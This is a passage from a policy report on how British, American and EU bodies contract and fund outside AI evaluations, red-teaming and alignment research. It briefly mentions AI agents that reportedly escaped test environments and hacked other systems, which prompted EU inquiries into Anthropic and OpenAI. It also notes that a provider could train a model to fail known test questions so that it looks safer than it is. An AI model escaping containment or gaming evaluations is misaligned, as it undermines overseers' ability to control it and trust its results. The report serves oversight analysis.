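Smarter Society and Capgemini were intermediaries. Using them let a small commercial team deal with many evaluators quickly, but it makes the spending harder to follow. DSIT did not publish how much of the £2.3 million would go to test builders and how much to administration, and the notices did not name the test builders.

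DSIT described the expected products most clearly in Pattern Labs' next contract, worth £459,875. DSIT (2024) listed three kinds of product that the company "may produce":

- reports on new attacks against AI systems and on defences against them
- code that carries out the attacks and defences, with experiments to test them
- sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

Pattern Labs was to work out the exact requirements with AISI's researchers at the start and then meet one of them every week. Such meetings partly make up for the difficulty of specifying the work fully in advance, because the researcher can redirect it. They also let the institute learn the supplier's methods before the contract ends.

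Other contracts were for finished tests. DSIT (2025) paid Rethink Priorities £545,000 to build capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. These are convenient for a buyer because a computer can grade the result and the institute can try the exercises before accepting them. DSIT (2024) also paid Gray Swan £440,000 for capture-the-flag exercises, including a simulated attack from start to finish, and for tests of how easily an attacker can bypass an AI agent's safeguards.

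Ownership of the tests matters because a test loses value once AI developers have it. If a supplier keeps the rights and sells the same questions to a developer that trains a model on them, a high score will be weak evidence of the model's general ability. DSIT probably had this danger in mind when it asked Gray Swan for "non-public" exercises, but its notices do not set out who owns the finished work. A reader would need the contract itself to find out. DSIT attached redacted documents to the Gray Swan notice, and a listing of Faculty's contract, DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), refers to a redacted order form.

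### The British record so far

The table shows 19 contracts for evaluations and related research, taken from DSIT's notices. "List" means a dynamic purchasing system. Each date is when the contract started or when DSIT signed or announced it.

| Date | Supplier | Work | Value | Route | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | Faculty | Research on safeguards, fraud and other risks | £1,054,475 | Direct | Not given |
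| Jan 2024 | FutureHouse | Biology tests | £235,084 | Direct | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | Gray Swan | Safeguards and hacking tests | £128,770 | Direct | Not given |
| Feb 2024 | Pattern Labs | Hacking tests and advice | £195,434, later £293,151 | Direct | Not given |
| Mar 2024 | Signature Science | Chemistry tests | £148,897 | Direct | 1 |
| June 2024 | Gray Swan | Hacking and safeguards tests | £440,000 | List | Not given |
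| July 2024 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tests | £400,000 | List | 4 |
| Aug 2024 | Imperial College Projects | Laboratory trial | £210,281 | List | 2 |
| Sept 2024 | Pattern Labs | Attacks and defences | £459,875 | List | Not given |
| Oct 2024 | Smarter Society | Running the evaluation fund | £2,300,000 | List | Not given |
| Nov 2024 | Faculty | Safeguards threat modelling | £298,630 | List | Not given |
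| Dec 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Hacking tests | £545,000 | List | Not given |
| Dec 2024 | Capgemini | Support with outside evaluators | £1,875,000 | List | Not given |
| Feb 2025 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tests | £950,000 | Open | 3 |
| June 2025 | Mila | International AI Safety Report | £720,000 | Direct | Not given |
| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Hacking and autonomy | £2,500,000, up to £5,000,000 | List | 18 |
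| Aug 2025 | Prolific | Study participants | £5,000,000 | List | 2 |
| Oct 2025 | SaferAI | Review of AISI's methods | £63,543 | Direct | 1 |
| Jan 2026 | RAND Europe | Risks to infrastructure | £348,959 | List | Not given |

The contracts add up to about £18 million over two years, or £20.5 million if the Rethink Priorities UK contract reaches its maximum. The true total is higher. DSIT reports that it also awarded a contract called *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* in January 2024, and DSIT (2026) records that it has bought support services such as security from Avella. The contracts counted here come to £9 million or £10 million a year, only about a sixth of the average £60 million a year that the institute will have from 2026–27. AISI therefore appears to use contracts to supplement its own staff rather than replace them.

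Half the contracts were worth £440,000 or less, which would pay for only a handful of specialists for a year. But Prolific, Rethink Priorities UK and Smarter Society together account for more than half of the contracts' total value.

After March 2024 the institute mostly stopped using direct awards. Of its next 14 contracts, 11 went through a purchasing list, one went through an open tender, and two were awarded directly, to Mila and to SaferAI, a French non-profit. DSIT (2025) paid SaferAI to review AISI's methods of assessing risk, and again cited technical reasons for the direct award without saying what they were. Paying for criticism of its methods is sensible, but a reviewer the institute picked without competition is less convincing as an independent check.

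The institute received 18 bids for work on hacking and autonomy, which suggests that it had a real choice of suppliers. It received only two to four bids in each chemistry and biology competition, where suppliers may need laboratories and people with rare training. If governments struggle to find good evaluators, they will probably struggle in biology before they do in hacking.

The institute also kept returning to suppliers it knew, despite competition. Faculty, Gray Swan and Pattern Labs all began with direct awards and later won contracts through a purchasing list. Together with Deloitte and Rethink Priorities, they hold 10 of the 19 contracts. They may simply have done good work, but a firm that has already built tests for an institute also knows what its staff want. DSIT described Gray Swan's later contract as building on existing work, which would have been harder for a newcomer.

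The suppliers include consultancies, AI security companies, non-profits and a university-owned company. Four of the first five were American, so the institute bought expertise that it could not easily have hired into a British government department.

Buying through a purchasing list has sometimes been fast. RAND Europe's competition closed on 5 December 2025, and work began a month later. Smarter Society started 12 days after bids closed. But Pattern Labs and Rethink Priorities each waited 103 days in 2024 for contracts through a list, and Deloitte waited 150 days after bids closed in the open tender. A developer could release a new model in that time, so an institute that wants outside help with pre-deployment testing needs a contract in place before it hears about the model.

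Late and careless publication makes it harder for outsiders to check any of this. DSIT published the Smarter Society notice 353 days after making the award. It published the notice of Rethink Priorities' £545,000 contract two days after the contract ended, and filed it under "Surveillance system". It titled the Prolific notice "5000000". The Gray Swan notice of 8 August 2024 lists a start date in June and an award date of 28 August, 20 days after the notice itself.

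An outsider cannot be sure how much competition there was for seven of the contracts in the table. Their notices appeared on one of the government's two publication sites, where the category for purchasing lists covers both competitions and direct purchases, and DSIT did not give the number of bids. Even careful notices omit the losing prices, the sum that DSIT finally paid, any judgement of the work, and whether the supplier also works for AI developers.

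### What CAISI has bought

The American centre's purchases are harder to trace. When SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity non-profit, announced that it would build biological tests for the EU AI Office, it mentioned an earlier award from CAISI for similar work but gave no date or value. Federal award records provide some of the details.

The competition that SecureBio won was NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). NIST wanted suppliers who could help test advanced models as needed. It opened the competition to all and used a simplified procedure for commercial services. NIST still lacked internal approvals required by a presidential order on saving money, and warned bidders that it might cancel. Bids were due on 17 June 2025, and on 14 August NIST chose five organisations: Battelle, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio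 and Signature Science.

Each of them received a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for future purchases but does not commit the government to buy anything. When CAISI needs work done, NIST places a separate order under the agreement. The agreements ran for one year and could be extended four times, by one year each time. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* lists an order to SecureBio for about $332,000 on 17 October 2025, four months after bids closed.

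The maximum combined value of the agreements is unclear. NIST gave a total ceiling of $3 million in its award notice, and Signature Science (2025) referred to orders under a $3 million ceiling. But Federal Compass lists $3 million as the ceiling for SecureBio's agreement alone. If each of the five suppliers has its own $3 million ceiling, the combined maximum is $15 million, which is more than CAISI's allocation of up to $10 million for fiscal 2026.

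NIST has agreements with five suppliers, so it can choose the one that suits each task and switch to another if the work is poor. Britain has usually picked a single supplier for each contract and would have to run a new competition to replace it. But NIST's suppliers have no guaranteed orders, which gives them less reason to keep scarce specialists available, so the people NIST wants may be busy.

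NIST has also hired Analygence to develop tasks that assess advanced models' cybersecurity abilities. HigherGov (2025), a company that compiles federal award data, lists the order as worth up to $2,095,338, starting in September 2025 and due to last a year. The record names NIST, not CAISI, as the buyer, but the work may be for CAISI, since the subject falls within its remit and the order's internal reference number is only two away from that of the chemical and biological agreements.

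NIST placed the Analygence order under an existing arrangement for cybersecurity support, allowed only small businesses to compete, and received two bids. The order pays for hours worked, so the supplier has less to gain from skimping on quality than the fixed-fee contractor in Hart and colleagues' model, but also little reason to finish quickly. NIST therefore needs someone who can judge how long a good task should take to write.

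American records, unlike British ones, show how much money the government has committed so far. HigherGov lists about $814,000 committed to Analygence, well below the maximum. SecureBio's order brings the traceable commitments to about $1.1 million, compared with contracts worth £18 million in Britain. CAISI may well have bought more through orders that do not mention it by name.

American records contain much less detail about the work itself. An outsider can learn from British notices how many people a study needs, what a laboratory trial compares or how often a supplier meets AISI's staff. The records for the SecureBio and Analygence orders give little more than a title, a sum and some dates. Signature Science has listed services it can offer CAISI, including laboratory studies with novices and attempts to extract dangerous information from models, but the list is not evidence that CAISI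 has ordered any of them.

CAISI may also buy computing services. In *AI Model Hosting and Inference*, NIST asked companies about running open-weight models for CAISI to evaluate. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes this as an attempt to gauge what the private sector could provide, so it came before any purchase.

CAISI's own chemistry, biology and cyber teams develop, run and interpret evaluations, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the centre's new name. This suggests that CAISI buys test material and specialist help while its staff make the final judgements, much as at AISI. But none of the centre's six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. If CAISI buys more outside work before it recruits again, the same few people will have to specify and check all of it.

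## Hiring contractors to help enforce the EU AI Act

A contractor's mistake in a test for the British or American institute may result in bad advice to the government, while a similar mistake for the EU AI Office could contribute to a fine or keep a model off the European market. Companies facing those penalties have good lawyers and a strong reason to look for weaknesses in the evidence and in the contractor that produced it.

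### What the Commission can do to a company

Articles 89, 92 and 93 of the AI Act matter most for contractors. They apply to "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market.

Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether providers comply with the Act and follow any code of practice they have signed. It also lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain to the office about the model's provider. Much of this monitoring needs no special powers, since officials can read a company's published reports or try a model that is already on sale.

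Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance, if the documents it has obtained from the provider are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risks arise from the abilities of the most powerful models and could cause significant harm across the EU. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states, before an evaluation. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf, and may demand access to the model.

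Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to comply with its obligations, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure. A model's dangerous score may help to show that the provider failed to assess or reduce a risk, but the score alone does not mean that the provider broke the law.

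The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

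Under that regulation, the Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. This access can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the ability to change the system's state during a test. The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. These constraints probably include safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous questions, so the AI Office could demand the kind of access that AISI has to negotiate for elicitation.

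The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that the provider does not learn the questions. A provider that knew them could train its model to refuse or fail those questions without removing the underlying ability, making the model look safer than it is. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had urged the Commission to write the forms of access into the regulation, arguing that the Commission's ability to detect systemic risks depended on them.

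### The six-lot tender

The AI Office began looking for contractors more than a year before it could use these powers. In spring 2025 it announced a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The estimate had risen to €9.33 million by the time the formal notice appeared in July, according to a copy in licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme for technology.

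In the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, officials divided the work into six lots, which different suppliers could win. Five lots each cover one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyber offence, meaning the use of AI to attack computer systems
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system
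- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act, must always assess the first four of these risks. The contractors are therefore building tests for the same risks that the companies report on, which should let the AI Office compare its results with the companies' results.

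The tasks vary somewhat between these five lots but cover nearly every part of an evaluation. Each contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a threat model, specific scenarios and thresholds. It builds new tests and fits existing public ones into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template for assessing the risk. The AI Office can order more complex work, such as uplift studies or red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The contractor also briefs the office regularly on new models, incidents and elicitation methods.

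The work on thresholds comes closest to making policy. A threshold is the test result at which a model counts as risky enough to need action, so setting one requires a judgment about how much danger the public should accept. Biosecurity specialists can estimate how much a model with a given score would help an attacker, but officials should decide how much help is too much, and they should be able to explain a threshold without simply citing the contractor's advice.

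The sixth lot covers software for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), cloud computing support, and methods for running complex tests. AISI built its own testing platform, Inspect, but the AI Office decided to buy one. The AI Office's staff will need to understand the software well, because a fault could affect the results in all five areas of risk.

The Commission wants the new tests to be "private to the Commission", which should stop a contractor from selling the same questions to a developer. But the notice's description of the work does not cover who owns the tests, what methods a contractor may reuse or whether it may work for AI developers at the same time. Those terms belong in the tender specification and the signed contracts. They will matter if a company challenges a test, because the Commission may have to show that the questions did not leak and that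 the people who wrote them had no stake in the result.

The budget is small for so much work. If the Commission divided the €9.33 million equally, each lot would get about €1.56 million, or about €520,000 a year for three years. At the consultancy rate in the earlier cost example, £330,000 per person-year, that would pay for about four person-years per lot over the three years. Non-profits may charge less, and the lots need not be equal. But the whole tender comes to about €3.1 million a year, while AISI's contracts have averaged at least £9 million a year.

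### Who won

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors. The best documented of the other lots covers sociotechnical risks. It went to Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, which describes the project in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*.

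| Lot | Risk or subject | Lead contractor | Others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN weapons | FAR.AI | SecureBio and SaferAI as partners; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Unclear | Unclear |
| 3 | Loss of control | Unclear | Unclear |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Unclear | FAR.AI as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
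| 6 | Testing AI agents | Unclear | Unclear |

Within the CBRN group, FAR.AI contributes red-teaming, SaferAI works on risk models, GovAI helps with threat models, Nemesys Insights provides knowledge of the weapons, and Equistamp does the engineering for the tests. SecureBio will adapt its existing Virology Capabilities Test, write new questions where there are gaps and measure how human experts perform. Combining these organisations is sensible because few have all the skills needed, but the AI Office may have to trace a disputed result through several of them, including some it did not hire directly.

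Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. Technopolis Group says its new contract includes producing a technical toolkit for checking compliance. It therefore knows the rules well, but it may be slow to notice faults in an approach it helped develop.

Bids closed on 25 August 2025. Technopolis began work in January 2026, and FAR.AI announced its contract on 2 February. The contractors had about six months to prepare before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Technopolis's project runs until the end of 2028 and FAR.AI's lasts three years, so both should still be available when the rules start to apply to older models.

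### Contractors, appointed experts and the scientific panel

The AI Office also gets help from people outside the tender, whose legal roles differ from those of the contractors. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a particular model under Article 92, and it can consult the Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

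| | Tender contractor | Expert appointed under Article 92 | Scientific Panel member |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the Commission chooses them | Competition for each lot | Open call, standing list, direct choice from the panel, or public procurement | Open call, then appointment for two years |
| Payment | Contract price | Depends on the appointment | Expenses, and a fee for certain tasks |
| Ties to AI companies | Depends on the contract | Must be independent; the Commission examines recent contracts | No job or contract with any AI provider |
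| What they can set in motion | Nothing directly | Carry out a formal evaluation | Issue a formal alert with the rest of the panel |

The panel can issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a specific risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information or evaluate the model, but does not have to. A contractor that found the same risk could only tell the AI Office about it, perhaps in a regular briefing.

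Members of the scientific panel serve as individuals and cannot send a colleague in their place. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience. Applicants had to declare their professional ties from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints. The Commission pays members only for work that the AI Office has requested. Paying by the task limits their financial dependence on the office, but busy researchers may put less time into the panel than a contractor with a salaried team would.

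At least four-fifths of the members should come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Of the 60 on the European Commission's list, 11 come from other countries, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada. The quota restricts the Commission's choice, because many of the leading specialists in the field are American or British.

The groups can overlap. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, sits on the panel, and the Commission may appoint panel members as Article 92 experts without a further selection process. The panel's independence rules concern ties to AI providers, so they don't bar people who work for a Commission contractor. But if Gleave helped write a panel alert about biological weapons based on FAR.AI's tests, the alert would look less like a second opinion.

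Article 92 experts face closer scrutiny than the panel. Under its July regulation, the European Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also look at the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. An organisation that had recently tested models for a developer might therefore be allowed to write a test but not to use it as the expert in a formal evaluation.

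The Commission must also take into account whether it has appointed the expert to evaluate models before. Repeat appointments could make an expert reluctant to disappoint the office, but they also give the expert useful experience. Specialists in chemistry and biology seem scarce, judging by the few bids for AISI's contracts, so a strict reading of this rule could leave the Commission with very few experts in those fields.

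The contractors' on-demand work falls between these roles. FAR.AI is supplying a tool if it only gives officials a set of questions, but it seems to be carrying out an evaluation on the Commission's behalf if it uses the Commission's special access to attack a company's model. The company could then argue that FAR.AI must meet the requirements for an appointed expert. The Commission would be safer making a formal appointment, which the regulation allows for people hired through public procurement.

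AI companies also hire evaluators themselves under the Code of Practice. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office invited specialists to a workshop on how independent and well qualified these evaluators should be. It said the discussion would not cover the panel or the experts the Office itself appoints. The outcome will matter to anyone who wants private bodies to take on more oversight.

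### From a contractor's test to a Commission decision

Suppose a contractor writes 200 private questions about how to rescue failed experiments with viruses. It gives them to 20 practising virologists, who score 50 per cent on average. After a workshop with the contractor, the AI Office decides that a model which clearly beats this average needs strong safeguards.

A company then releases a new model. The contractor reports in a routine briefing that the model seems unusually good at biology, and the AI Office asks the company for its own test results. Officials find the reply inadequate and consult the AI Board. The Commission formally demands access to the model and appoints two virologists from its standing list to run the private questions.

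The company can object to either virologist in writing, for example because one of them recently advised a competitor, but it cannot veto them. The Commission may end an appointment after such an objection if the company has proved "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not qualify. It may also act if an expert's circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence.

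The model scores 58 per cent, eight points above the human average. The standard error of its score is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the virologists' individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average is 15 / √20, or about 3.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.4²), or about 4.9 points. The model's lead is about 1.6 times that, below the usual threshold of about two.

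With 100 virologists instead of 20, the standard error of the human average would fall to 1.5 points, and the same lead would be about 2.1 times the standard error of the difference. A better analysis would also compare the model and the experts question by question. An adviser might accept the weaker evidence from 20 virologists as a useful warning, but a regulator needs evidence that can withstand a challenge from a well-funded company, so large human baselines are especially valuable to the AI Office.

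If the contractor recruits more virologists and the lead holds up, officials still have to judge whether it amounts to a serious and substantiated concern. They would want to know whether answering these questions helps an attacker, whether the model's safeguards work and whether other models already offer the same help. They then have to choose a measure that suits the risk. Requiring better safeguards may be enough, while a recall would also take the model away from every legitimate user.

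The contractor can advise on these questions but cannot decide them. In *Meroni* (1958), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the forerunner of the Commission could delegate clearly defined executive tasks to outside bodies, but not wide discretion over policy. The American ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions has a similar effect. Officials who simply signed a contractor's recommendation would also find it hard to defend their reasons in court.

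If the company refuses to act, the Commission can open proceedings that may end in a fine. It must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company might argue that the questions were unrepresentative, that the graders made mistakes or that it had already dealt with the risk. Three weeks is enough to check the arithmetic, but very little time to recruit a new group of virologists and repeat the study.

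The company also has a right to see the evidence, which creates a problem when test questions need to stay secret. If its engineers see all 200 questions, the European Commission can hardly use them again. Under the regulation, the company receives the documents mentioned in the findings with confidential parts removed, while named lawyers and technical experts who are not its employees can normally see the full file. They must keep what they see secret, and the Commission can make them read the file on its premises. This is probably the best available compromise, but a company may complain that its own engineers, who know the model best, cannot examine the questions used as evidence against it.

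The Commission would then decide whether the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and how much to fine it. The company could appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A judge may be reluctant to second-guess a technical finding, but would expect the Commission to explain how it reached that finding and why it rejected the company's objections.

If there is an urgent risk of serious harm and the evidence appears to show an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. A contractor's first result could therefore have its greatest effect when nobody has yet tried to reproduce it and officials have had the least time to check it. In the virology case, officials should at least have a second team run a sample of the questions before they act.

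The AI Office has some people who could do this. The European Commission lists nine of its staff as authors of a 2026 paper in *Science* on how thorough evaluations of AI risk should be. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes plans to recruit about 40 more people for enforcement during 2027, subject to the budget. The technology specialists among them would run evaluations and investigate possible infringements, and some of the operations staff could help manage contracts. But new staff start on one-year contracts and can stay for no more than six years, even with extensions. A company may face officials with much less experience than its own staff, and the AI Office could come to rely on contractors to remember how earlier tests worked.

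### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission may soon have real cases to investigate. By mid-October 2026, it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

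On 9 October the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models. It also discussed self-improving AI systems and how well people can monitor models. The European Commission named no company and mentioned no contractors in its short account of the meeting. FAR.AI and Technopolis described no particular investigation when they announced their contracts in February, so it is unclear whether any contractor has taken part in these inquiries.

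The contractor for the loss-of-control lot would be an obvious source of help, for example in reconstructing how an agent escaped or testing whether a newer model would do the same. But some of the dispute is about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests in which these incidents happened, as some lawyers argue. The Commission and perhaps the courts will have to decide that legal question, because technical evidence about what the agents did cannot settle it.

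## Funding outside research through grants

Grants work better than contracts when nobody can describe the necessary work in advance. The EU AI Office can describe the tests it wants from a contractor, at least roughly, before the work starts. But nobody yet knows which method would show whether certain ways of training a model make it more likely to deceive people. An institute that wants to find out can invite researchers to propose methods and fund several that start from conflicting assumptions.

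Grants also reach people who would never bid for a contract. An economist who studies incentives has no AI test to sell and is not an approved supplier, but may have good ideas about how to stop AI agents from colluding.

In return, the institute gives up much of its control over what it gets and when. A grantee may discover in May that the original question made no sense, which can be a useful finding but does not help officials who have to test a new model in June. Under the rules of the Alignment Project, Britain's largest programme, a team that cannot finish must tell the funders, who may stop paying or ask for part of the money back, but officials would still lack the test they needed.

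Recipients also own what they make. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the funders get a free worldwide licence to use the results and to let others use them. This arrangement works well for a new method that the institute wants everyone to adopt, but much less well for secret test questions, because a licence does not by itself stop the owner from sharing them with AI developers.

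### Britain's three programmes

The UK AI Security Institute's first programme was the Systemic AI Safety Grants, announced at the Seoul AI Summit in May 2024. The grants fund research on systems in which people are starting to use AI, such as hospitals, power grids and workplaces. Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the selection. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose the final 20. Each award was up to £200,000, so the grants cost at most £4 million.

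The winners include Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham, who proposed ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. The Health and Safety Executive's research centre is studying AI in high-hazard industries. Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford are working on how AI should handle hard choices. A government buyer would probably find it difficult to write a specification for the Oxford project.

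The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, is closer to the institute's own testing. It offered academics and non-profits worldwide £50,000 to £200,000 for research on subjects such as cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to bypass safeguards. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* gives its total as £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 awards. Officials asked for research that would not happen without the money and told applicants that their findings could feed into tests of real models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

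Applications to the Challenge Fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), a government website for public contracts. The notice does not show how many applicants won funding. It lists 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end date, so it does not show how long the projects last.

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 and funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The research covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. The British government, other governments, philanthropists and AI companies contribute to the project.

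| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
| Total | At most £4 million | £5 million | £27 million |
| Applications | More than 300 | Unclear | More than 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | Unclear | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | Unclear | 60 |
| Success rate | Below 6.7% | Unclear | Below 7.5% |

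### How the Alignment Project chose its grantees

Applicants first sent in an expression of interest, a short form covering the problem, the expected products and the budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria for judging it, all of which an application had to meet. The proposal had to be relevant, feasible and new, with results that somebody could act on and a team that was likely to deliver.

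The institute's own researchers, whom it calls research sponsors, did the first quality review. The three main answers on each form could total 1,200 words, so 800 applications could contain almost a million words. The institute had planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September 2025, one week after the deadline, which left little time to review each application even if many arrived early.

Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor to improve the proposal. The timetable allowed four weeks for this, although the institute told applicants elsewhere that it typically takes three. Sponsors could help narrow the question, criticise the method, point out risks and adjust the budget. They also checked the full application before submission.

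The sponsors took no part in the final assessment, because the institute did not want them to argue for proposals they had helped to write. Expert reviewers studied the full applications, and a moderation board considered them. Individual funders could also score proposals by their own criteria. This separation is sensible, but the sponsors still had a lot of influence because they had reviewed the first round. Their coaching may also have made it harder for the reviewers to judge how good the applicants were without help.

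*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most 12.6 per cent of applicants therefore reached the second stage, and at most 7.5 per cent were funded, but 59 per cent of those shortlisted succeeded. In the systemic grants, the success rates at the two stages were closer, with about 27 per cent of applicants shortlisted and 24 per cent of those funded. The Alignment Project's early cut spared most unsuccessful applicants the work of writing a full proposal and let the sponsors concentrate on applicants with a good chance.

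These numbers are evidence against the idea that the expertise gap exists because too few outside experts are willing to work with government. Hundreds of research teams wanted to work on a government's AI safety problems, on its terms. But the numbers do not show that those teams could have tested a new model by a fixed date.

Winners sign a non-negotiable funding agreement. The institute then pays them monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. A team with a £450,000 grant for six months' work would have to spend about £75,000 a month before getting it back. A university can usually manage that, but a small non-profit may not be able to. The institute will pay in advance only in exceptional cases.

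Other rules affect who can take part. The institute invited people who were beginning to explore alignment, but it recommended projects of four to six months and would not pay for training. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, so most doctoral students could join a project but not lead one. These terms suit established mathematicians or economists who are new to AI better than people who are new to research.

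The institute had planned to decide on the grants between 5 and 19 November 2025, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced them only on 19 February 2026, more than five months after applications closed. That gap is about as long as Deloitte's wait for its contract after the open tender for chemistry and biology tests, though grant applicants may have heard before the announcement.

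### Where the £27 million comes from and what it includes

The £27 million averages £450,000 across 60 projects, but a typical team may not receive that amount in cash. The institute told applicants that a package could include money, cloud computing credits and help from expert researchers. It has not published how much of the total is credits. If credits made up a fifth, the average cash award would be £360,000.

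The funding appears to combine cash and computing resources. Amazon Web Services, one of the original backers, provides computing resources. OpenAI describes its contribution of $7.5 million (£5.6 million) as a grant, which suggests cash. Two Canadian winners each get C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for the first year, plus computing resources, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where they work. At least some teams therefore receive far less than £450,000 in cash.

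Officials have also described the total in different ways. In February 2026 both the government and the UK AI Security Institute said £27 million was "available" for research. The institute later said in *The Alignment Project* that it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round. If the earlier wording was the accurate one, some of the money may have been left for later projects, and the average award would be below £450,000.

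The fund started with just over £15 million and grew because the institute found more good proposals than it could afford. Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, wrote publicly that about 100 applications were very promising and that he was short of £13 million to £17 million. New partners then helped add £12 million. That nearly covered the lower end of the shortfall he had estimated, yet the institute funded only 60 projects. Budgets may have grown during the weeks with sponsors, or the expert reviewers may have been less impressed than the institute's staff had been.

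### What the projects are meant to produce

The institute has described the plans for three of the 60 projects in some detail. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to be as unlikely as possible to pursue its own goals. Another part of the system tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it.

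The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems after their release. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember. A company can make an AI agent forget an earlier conversation, which an employer cannot do with a person, so there may be ways to influence an agent's behaviour that economists have never had to consider.

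Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a larger scale and examine whether developers could use it to steer training towards safer models.

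In Canada, Linglong Kong will test whether a statistical method can correct bad behaviour while a model is still learning, and Bei Jiang will try to estimate how often models fail in ways too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Jiang's project has the most obvious use for evaluations. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 conversations has only about a 1 per cent chance of catching it.

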